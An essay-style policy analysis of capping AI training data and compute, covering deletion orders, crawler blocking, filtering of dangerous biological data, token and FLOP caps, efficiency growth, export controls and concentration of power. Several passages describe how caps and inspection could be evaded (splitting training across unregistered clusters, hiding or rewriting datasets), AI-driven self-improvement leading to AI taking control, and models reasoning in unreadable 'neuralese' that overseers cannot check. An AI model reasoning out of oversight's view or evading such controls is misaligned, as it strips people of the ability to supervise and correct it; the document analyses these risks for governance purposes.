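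Deleting the data alone would achieve little, because the model's parameters already reflect it. Billions of documents have shifted the same parameters, so nobody can isolate one document's influence and remove it. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that suppress particular knowledge, but the knowledge often returns after a little more training. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the unlawful data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model.

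That makes deletion the most powerful of these legal tools and probably explains why no authority has used it against a frontier model. Deleting one would take a working product away from millions of people because of a fault in part of its training data. Deletion also doesn't work once a developer has released the parameters for download, because other people then hold copies. And a company that had to start again would have better methods and faster chips than it had the first time.

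### Blocked websites and hoarded data

Website owners can restrict the copying of their pages without going to court. Most begin with robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors, or crawlers, may copy which pages. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, examined the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of training text. It found that within a year, owners had used these files to bar crawlers from about 5 percent of the text in C4, and from more than a quarter of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites.

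A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it, though under EU law the file can also serve as a legal opt-out. Site owners who want to block crawlers can require a login or use a service that recognizes crawlers and refuses them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025 and introduced a way for sites to charge crawlers for access.

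Blocking does not affect pages that crawlers have already copied. The archive Common Crawl has published snapshots of the web for more than fifteen years, and anyone can download them. New pages can also be collected indirectly. Reddit, which sells access to its users' posts, is suing the search company Perplexity and several data suppliers, which it accuses of taking the posts from Google's search results. Blocking has therefore raised the price of new text and encouraged licensing deals, but it has not created a general shortage.

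Large platforms hold data that outside crawlers can't reach, such as private messages and records of what people click. The two main approaches open to competition authorities are to restrict how platforms use this data and to make them share it, which have opposite effects on the amount available for AI. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent, which reduces what one company can use. In the United States, a judge ordered Google in September 2025 to share part of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors, and Google appealed. Such an order weakens a monopoly by giving more companies material for building AI.

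### Dangerous biological data

Controls on biological data are meant to limit one ability rather than AI in general. A model trained without detailed information about dangerous viruses should be less useful to someone who wants to make such a virus. Developers can leave this information out of a training set, scientists and journals can decide not to publish it, and governments can attach conditions to the research they fund.

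The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, tried this with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving those viruses. But the institute released Evo 2 for download, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans.

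The effects of filtering have lasted longer in language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. The models knew far less about the subject but did as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They still lacked most of the knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of biological text. But they could use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the conversation, so a terrorist with the right documents could get around the filter.

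Most known viral genomes are already in public databases, and nobody can withdraw them. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict only the most dangerous new data, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread between people. Approved scientists would study it on secure computers. This limit is very moderate and probably the easiest to defend, because it would barely affect ordinary users. It would not slow the development of general-purpose models.

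### A direct cap

A direct cap would set a maximum number of training tokens. Its effect on compute depends on how large a model developers would train on the permitted data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that a fixed amount of compute went furthest with about 20 tokens for each parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the matching model has D/20 parameters, and the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives

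training compute ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D².

One trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ten trillion tokens would suit a model with 500 billion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Cutting the data tenfold therefore cuts the training compute a hundredfold, because the suitable model is also ten times smaller. By the same formula, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 1.8 trillion tokens, and Aguirre's example of 10^27 FLOP to about 58 trillion.

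A developer could still train a larger model on the permitted trillion tokens, but the gains would shrink toward zero. Suppose limited size and limited data each account for half of a model's prediction error, and increasing either size or data tenfold halves the error it causes. A developer who can increase both tenfold halves the total error. A developer under the cap can reduce only the error due to size, so even an infinitely large model would just halve the total. On these assumptions, a strict data cap would have much of the effect of a compute cap.

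Developers have since found several ways to weaken the link between training data and compute. For example, they train small models for much longer than the 2022 rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter. That took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what the rule implies for that much data. A moderate law is supposed to restrict the models that use the most compute and leave smaller ones alone, but a cap of 1 trillion tokens would have forbidden this model, which can run on a good laptop, while allowing a much larger one that used more compute.

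Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset helped a model almost as much as new text, and that further passes helped less. If a cap counted each document only once, developers could get close to four times the effective data and, by the formula, use about sixteen times the compute.

Synthetic data, which existing models write, is a larger gap. Developers can use these models to write textbooks, worked solutions and computer programs for their successors. The novelist Robin Sloan (2025) argues in *Is it okay?* that nothing can replace the enormous variety of writing on the web, because people produced it for real and different reasons. He adds that a model can make sense of synthetic lessons only after it has learned from the web, and that another web-trained model usually wrote the lessons. He is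 probably right about where the ability comes from, but this does not help a government that introduces a cap now, because models that learned from the web already exist.

Reinforcement learning needs even less human text, so a cap on such text would hardly affect it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers, totaling a few million tokens. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at each problem and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 100 billion tokens to learn from. The same method works wherever a program can grade the attempts, as with software and computer-checked proofs.

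Legislators could close these gaps by applying the limit to every token a model processes in training, whatever its source, and counting repeated tokens each time. Inspectors would then have to monitor the training run itself. If they can do that, they can also measure the compute directly, so a separate limit on data would add little.

### The case for small data

Some people want smaller datasets for their own sake. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that developers should curate and document their data instead of collecting as much as they can. The journalist Wendy Grossman and the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft developed the idea in a 2023 talk, which Grossman recounts in net.wars' *Small data*. They favored small, carefully chosen datasets for models with specific purposes. Such models would need less energy and raise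 fewer problems with copyright and privacy. Ordinary organizations could build them, which might also reduce the dominance of a few large companies. Grossman imagines a pocket-sized personal model trained on material its owner selects, and hospitals that share computation without sharing patients' records.

Specialized models can be extremely good. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. Curation can also help language models. In 2023 Microsoft trained phi-1, a small programming model, on only 7 billion tokens of selected code and textbook-style lessons, and it matched much larger models on simple tests. But OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the lessons, so phi-1 shows how useful good data is, but not that Microsoft could have produced that data without a large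 model.

Grossman and Crowcroft also wrongly predicted that large models would deteriorate as AI-written text filled the web, and thought the technology might be a dead end. General models have instead improved greatly since 2023. Models do deteriorate in experiments where each one learns mostly from the unfiltered output of the one before, but developers avoid this by keeping human text in the training data and discarding bad synthetic text.

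The main reply to the small-data case is that limiting data would make AI weaker without making it fairer. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, raised this objection to a similar choice between giant datasets and "democratized AI". He argued that smaller datasets disable AI and do nothing to make it democratic. He also expects AI to gather far more data through sensors and tools than today's datasets contain.

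Downes is right about a cap on quantity. A company allowed only a trillion tokens would probably keep the text that serves its best customers and drop much of what it has in Welsh or Yoruba. The remaining text could be just as biased, and the company would still own the model. Curation has benefits, since people can inspect a small collection and remove private or abusive material. But a law could require curation without limiting the amount of data, and a hospital can already choose a specialized model if one suits it better. Narrow data may also make a model worse at its own specialty. Sloan thinks a model trained only on GitHub, the largest collection of public code, would be far less useful for programming than one also trained on everything else.

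### Why copies are hard to police

Even a very large dataset is easier to hide than a small cluster of chips. One trillion tokens take up about 4 terabytes as plain text, which fits on a single disk. Copying a dataset is also harder to notice than stealing a chip, because the original stays in place, and the copy may already have been sent abroad.

Inspectors usually cannot tell from a finished model which texts it was trained on. A model that reproduces a whole chapter was almost certainly trained on it, but models cannot reproduce most of their training texts this way. Statistical tests compare how well a model predicts a suspected document with how well it predicts similar ones, but the tests often do little better than guessing when a large model was trained on the document only once. Like Company faced this problem in its case against Google. Szpunar found no evidence that Google had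 used the publisher's articles for training, which was one reason he considered the question hypothetical.

Plaintiffs have usually made progress through internal documents. Thomson Reuters could prove copying because Ross's training memos still existed and thousands of their questions closely followed the wording of the headnotes. Since August 2025, EU law has also required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary describes the main sources without listing every work. A developer trying to conceal a forbidden collection could rewrite it with another model and delete the original.

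National borders make enforcement harder still. Japan's copyright law permits most AI training, so a company can train there on works that it could not freely use elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. Britain could ban the sale of such models, but that would be a rule about products, and officials would have to enforce it against downloads as well as companies.

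A data limit would be easier to enforce at a data center where inspectors already monitored the chips. Before training began, the company could give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The inspectors could then repeat random parts of the training run to confirm that it had used only the declared data. They would still have to rely on the company's account of where the text came from. But they would not need to find every hidden disk, because training a large model on hidden data would still require a great many chips.

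## Would limits on compute and data slow AI down?

Even a limit that inspectors can enforce will do little if developers learn to get the same results with fewer chips and less text. A cap could stop the growth in compute but might not stop these gains in efficiency, so its effect depends on how fast each is happening. Researchers have fairly good measurements of the growth in compute but very poor ones of the growth in efficiency.

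### Growth in compute and efficiency

The training compute of notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in 2023.

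This growth could slow without any law, though people have predicted a slowdown too early in the past. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model of 2012. It argued that such growth could not last long, partly because of the cost and the supply of chips, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

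Efficiency is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate how fast it improves. Researchers can pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how quickly that amount of compute fell. Or they can fit a statistical formula that relates compute, date and performance across many models.

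Both methods have little data to work with, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish between new models. In one comparison, GPT-5 matched a model released a month earlier while using about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency per year.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, from 2024, is threefold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold by its main method and at 10 or 20 by others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, a weighted average of 60, although the median across the performance levels it examined was 16. Epoch AI's survey gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

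*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that some of the lower estimates measure different things, even though they appear to confirm one another. For example, the 2024 estimate of about threefold a year is for the compute needed to train models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about the same figure from the price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

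For the most capable models, compute seems to have mattered more than efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares a nearly 5,000-fold increase in frontier training compute with a 7.5-fold gain from methods that developers share. Companies' own techniques made up to a 61-fold difference in the compute needed for the same performance, but mainly by fitting existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models. A compute cap would therefore remove the main source of past progress at the frontier but still allow considerable progress in less capable models.

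### How a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a law sets a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. After three years, developers could legally build what would first have taken

10^25 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

To keep capability constant, legislators would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year, to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. The table shows the results for other rates within Epoch AI's range.

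| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^25 cap admits after three years, in original FLOP | Cap that would hold capability still after three years | Time until a 10^25 cap admits what first took 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 10^22 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^19 | 1.2 years |

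These estimates are so far apart that a schedule of cuts written into law would almost certainly be wrong. Regulators would do better to test models regularly and adjust the limit based on the results. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends this approach for caps on a company's share of compute.

A falling cap would also become harder to enforce. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP. If that threshold fell threefold a year, it would reach 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and those could do that much computation in about a week. This difficulty is the practical reason for MIRI's ban on research into better methods.

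A cap on compute would slow AI considerably, even as gains in efficiency erode it. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency threefold, their product, which researchers call effective compute, grows about 12-fold a year, or 1,860-fold in three years. If a cap stops the growth in compute, developers have only the threefold gain in efficiency and need nearly seven years to get as far. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the progress developers would make in three years without a cap takes just under five with one.

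### Does efficiency depend on compute?

These calculations assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate under a cap, but Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, some of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from using the same idea in larger training runs.

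They then extended these trends to the compute companies were using in 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data accounted for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Smaller improvements, such as better activation functions and optimizers, together raised efficiency less than tenfold. If this is right, regulatory limits on compute may also substantially slow progress in algorithms.

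*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this finding to compute caps. Its figures come from an earlier version of the paper behind the finding, which gave a larger total efficiency gain. By those figures, efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, after three years under a 10^25 FLOP cap, developers could train a model that would have taken about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, instead of one that would have taken 3.5 × 10^26. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than its designers had estimated and that the case for also banning research is weaker.

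The experiments are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. They used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusion extrapolates across another five orders of magnitude. They also left out reinforcement learning and did not test better data. Models had also improved over the year before Epoch AI's survey without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if new methods depend on scale for their benefits.

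There is also evidence that researchers can invent many methods with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a 2025 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or on eight H100s. But this tally counts a small adjustment the same as the transformer, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

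Much of the gain in efficiency may come from data rather than algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest collection to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. They warn that large models may depend less on careful data selection, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

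A training run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about six billion tokens, fewer than the nine billion in the 2019 collection, so the improvement came from choosing better text, not from training on more of it. A cap on the number of tokens would have allowed nearly all of that improvement, but a limit on collecting text could have prevented some of it, because the better collections were selected from scrapes of the whole web. A token cap would restrict frontier models more, unless synthetic data can replace the missing text, which Patel and Han did not test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it.

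Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put compute and efficiency into one model. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is efficiency and C is training compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, and each new idea is harder to find than the last, so after a while

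growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute,

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the growth of all research compute halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. If compute stops growing, efficiency continues to improve but at an ever slower rate.

To illustrate, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. Time horizons have lengthened faster than expected since the paper was written, so both dates now look late, but the proportional relationship could still hold. They tested the relationship on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a nearly straight line with some leveling off at the top. The weakest assumption is that only compute limits research, so that more or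 better researchers, including AI systems, would make no difference.

### Ways around a training cap

Developers can make a model of legal size perform better by letting it reason for longer. In a 2025 analysis included in Epoch AI's survey, the first models trained to reason before answering did as well on science and mathematics tests as models with about ten times the training compute. On such problems, a 10^25 cap would allow the performance expected under a 10^26 cap from the first day. Users pay for the extra reasoning each time, but the price is falling. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A limit on training alone would affect none of this, which supports Aguirre's case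 for a second limit on how fast a system may run.

Splitting a large run into many small ones works less well as a way around a limit if the runs produce separate models, because ten small models do not add up to one large one. But a company can also keep training the same model in stages. A law that counted each stage separately would have little effect, so MIRI's draft limits further training too. Individual improvements made after the main training run have often helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, according to a 2023 study in the Epoch AI survey. Small runs are also enough for much research. A single 10^25 FLOP run uses as much compute as a million of Patel and Han's largest experiments. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore favors layered restrictions on research compute over a simple pause in training.

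Training a model across several sites can hide a violation of a cap on total FLOP, though the cap still applies to the combined total. Newer methods don't need very fast connections between sites, because each site trains its own copy of the model for tens or hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used one such method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventeenth of MIRI's limit. Google researchers reported in 2025 that the loss of performance from training this way shrank as models grew.

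If training across separate clusters works well enough, a hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to avoid registration under MIRI's draft, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days. To catch this, inspectors would have to notice the traffic between the clusters. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests treating each cluster as an island and sampling its optical links at random, so that the owner couldn't predict which ones inspectors would check. But this works only at clusters the inspectors know about.

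Developers can save even more compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger, stronger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, since somebody has to train the stronger model first. Under a worldwide cap, developers could distill models from before the cap but would have no new, larger ones to learn from. If only one country adopts a cap, its developers can keep distilling foreign models.

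AI systems that do AI research themselves could weaken a cap most. Economists study this possibility by measuring the returns to research. If doubling all past research effort more than doubles efficiency, these systems could speed up their own improvement even on a fixed number of chips. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and Epoch AI's survey finds two errors in them. They understate how fast efficiency has been improving, which makes runaway progress look less likely than it is, and they ignore the possibility that the gains came from larger training runs, which makes it look more likely. The survey leans against a sudden explosion but gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year, which would make almost any fixed training cap useless.

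### The one-year estimate

A cap on a company's research compute is meant to slow an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking control.

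*How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute* uses the AI Futures Project's model to simulate a tenfold cut in research compute, spread equally over experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the simulation, progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because a company keeps the models it has already trained and can go on improving them.

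In this model the slowdown is a power of the cut:

slowdown ≈ (cut in research compute)^0.78.

The exponent follows from the median result, since 10^0.78 is about 6. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the company uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D when it has no cap. Cutting that 4.4-fold, to the proposed 15 percent, would make progress about 3.2 times slower. A period of rapid improvement that would otherwise last five and a half months would take about a year and a half, adding roughly the year they estimate.

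The result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments need a lot of compute, which the modelers based on a poll of AI researchers. Their other large uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving now. The delay would be shorter if AIs doing research could learn much more from each experiment than people do, or if companies disguised capabilities work. For a similar proposal, the AI Futures Project assumed that companies would devote 5 percent of their compute to capabilities R&D and that discoveries from safety research would have the same effect as another 5 percent.

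The AI Futures Project says a constant percentage cap gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer that time later, when the danger is greater and AI could help with safety research. In its modeling, a deployment lag would slow those later stages more than the cap would.

### Would lifting a limit cause a sudden jump?

One objection to limits is that AI could advance abruptly when they are lifted. Suppose a cap holds training runs at 10^25 FLOP for three years while companies keep building data centers at the old rate. If the cap then ended suddenly, a company could start a run 69 times larger. Its model would probably be no more capable than the one it would have trained by then without a cap, but people would have no experience with the models in between.

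AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on compute would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities only if a government suddenly lifted the cap, a court struck it down, or companies evaded it, and if developers could then catch up quickly. They might not be able to, because a company learns from each large training run how to do the next. Its first attempt at 10^28 FLOP would go better if it had already managed 10^27. Raising the cap in steps would avoid most of the jump, though a court ruling against the cap could still remove it all at once.

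The danger is greater if AI systems can do the research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project. The agreement would pause software improvements from about 2030 but let compute grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks, and in 2040 it might take less than a day. Companies would also have a list of prohibited methods ready to use.

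Forethought would first stop the growth of hardware and let software improve slowly. Adding chips later would be easy, whereas few governments would agree to destroy data centers that had become valuable. The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could cause a very fast explosion when an international agreement ends. Its plan therefore places each country's data centers where the other could destroy them, but Forethought doubts that leaders would order the destruction. How much risk this adds also depends on what one expects without a limit, since someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly be fatal has little reason to fear a faster one.

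The design of a limit therefore matters more than the general objection suggests. A halt to new data centers leaves companies with little extra compute for research when the limit ends, though better methods can still accumulate in the meantime. A cap on the share of compute used for research leaves them with a great deal, because they could move chips from customers back to research within days.

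### Would developers turn to other methods?

Language models might never match people at everything, however large they become. Some people who fear superintelligence think that, in that case, it could be a mistake to limit these models. The models are absorbing enormous amounts of money and talent, and if they failed on their own, investors might abandon ambitious AI research. A limit could instead push companies toward other methods while they still have money to spend, and those methods might work better and be harder to understand.

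Almost any alternative to large language models would also need chips, because researchers would have to run experiments to find it and large training runs to learn what it could do. In the experiments that Epoch AI discusses, for example, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Researchers limited to tiny experiments would have noticed the improvement but could not have known how valuable it would become. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might perform worse at small scale but better at large scale, and nobody with only small computers would pursue those. After a ban on large language models, investors would also know that governments might ban the next approach.

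A smaller change of method seems more likely. Many current models reason in written text, which people can check. A company that could not add chips might save compute by letting a model reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. Forethought counts this as the main drawback of stopping hardware growth, and thinks very large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small ones without it. A compute cap could slow AI but also make it harder to supervise, unless the law also restricted unreadable reasoning.

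### China and the export controls

American export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of a limit on compute. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it has changed the rules repeatedly. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the first limits, and the government blocked those a year later. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

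The controls have left China with much less compute but have not kept it from building strong models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers redesigned the training to need less communication between chips, so the restriction encouraged efficiency. But the company's founder had said earlier in 2024 that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

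The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in capability. The best Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are therefore at least that far behind the American frontier. A ninefold gap in compute would take about 19 months to close at the historical growth rate, so China is much closer than its chips alone would suggest. This comparison is rough because it uses each country's total compute rather than the size of its largest training run. Copying probably explains much of the difference, since the AI Futures Project attributes a good deal of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States.

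The export controls are an imperfect guide to a worldwide cap, because Chinese developers had stronger foreign models to learn from, which nobody would have under a worldwide cap. An American limit would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, by giving them less to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped improving their models, China would need about a year to catch up.

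A year is far less than many supporters of limits want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Without one, an American halt that outlasted the American lead would still restrain American companies, but Chinese companies would then determine how fast AI advanced.

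## Would limits spread power over AI or concentrate it?

A limit on AI also affects who controls the AI that remains legal. Some critics of the technology industry expect limits on scale to weaken the few companies that can afford enormous training runs. Others expect limits to protect those companies from competition and leave them and governments with the strongest models. Both groups fear the outcome the Reverend Mother describes in *Dune*, where people who own machines enslave everyone else.

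### Scale as a source of power

The AI Now Institute blames today's concentration of power on "bigger-is-better" AI. Around 2012, it became clear that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and compute. The large technology companies already controlled both, along with the talent and the ways to make money from the results. In the institute's account, these companies also came to dominate research, and the field now treats scale as a proxy for performance. Even the apparent challengers relied on them for investment, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The institute concludes that "we can't fight tech oligarchy without rejecting the current industry trajectory".

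*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a company's advantage in compute grows. The company uses its compute to build better models, which attract customers, and spends the revenue on more compute. Researchers without comparable compute may be unable to check companies' claims about frontier models.

In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) explains why this control matters. An AI system maximizes a measurable objective, such as clicks on advertisements, and its owner chooses that objective. Kasy thinks most disputes about AI arise because people want different objectives, not because systems fail to achieve the ones they are given. An owner needs data, compute, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. Once researchers found that performance improved predictably with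 data and compute, better algorithms alone were not enough to compete. Companies spent so heavily on scale that universities and other noncommercial groups could not keep up.

Kasy doesn't think individual rights over data would help much. Suppose a health insurer wants to learn which traits predict a disease. It can use a method that hides whether any particular patient is in the data, so patients have no reason to refuse to share theirs. But the insurer can then deny cover to everyone with those traits, including people who shared nothing. Kasy instead wants the people affected by a system to help choose its objective, for example through randomly selected assemblies that work like juries.

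His argument supports democratic control better than it supports a cap. The insurer's model needs very little compute, and the owner of any legal model would still choose its objective. A cap would remove only the advantage that comes from larger training runs. If the leading company trains with 10^27 FLOP and its rivals with 10^25, a cap at 10^25 would remove a hundredfold advantage in compute, but the leader would keep its customers, data and data centers.

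How concentrated the industry is depends on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, uses an index that adds up the squares of each participant's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Developers of frontier models scored about 490 in 2025, roughly what 20 companies of equal size would score. But these shares are based on the number of models released, so a little-used model counts as much as a popular one. Three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud computing market. By country, frontier models score about 5,500, because almost all of them come from the United States and China.

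### Licenses and lock-in

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave an early version of the opposite argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers, many of whom had ties to OpenAI or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models and suggested that a regulator might license their release and potentially their development.

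Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so no developer can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. Insiders with full access can retrain the model, study its parameters and use it to build a better one. As their advantage grows, anyone who wants power will try to steal the model or get a job with access to it. The board that grants licenses could become the most powerful group in the world. Howard fears a return to feudalism, with compute as the valuable property that an elite owns.

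He would regulate how people use AI instead. Those who cause harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He also favors openly available models, so that many people can find dangers and defend against them. This approach works best for software, because a fix can reach millions of computers within days. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to make and distribute.

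Some of Howard's evidence is out of date. He thought many companies could train their own models instead of depending on the leaders, because GPT-4 had cost about $100 million and even the smallest company on his list of the world's 2,000 largest had annual revenue of $7 billion. Anthropic spent more than $7 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cost has kept most of those companies from training frontier models even without a licensing requirement, as the AI Now Institute's account would predict. Howard also said there was time to wait, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1 percent. Progress since 2023 makes that estimate a poor reason for delay.

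In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan applies the same fear to the current campaign against superintelligence. He opens by quoting the Reverend Mother and titles one section "Techno-feudalism by statute". Duncan considers extinction by AI about as worthy of attention as a planet-killing asteroid. He worries more that criminals will use cheap AI to attack power and water systems, many of which run on old, unencrypted protocols, and that a few companies will use fear to lock everyone else out.

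Duncan also doubts that the industry can supply independent overseers. By his rough estimate, a Bay Area engineer works with about 600 people in a decade. If each of them has worked with another 600, the total is 360,000, about the region's entire engineering workforce. He admits that the calculation ignores overlap between these circles, but the overlap makes a small field like AI safety even more closely connected.

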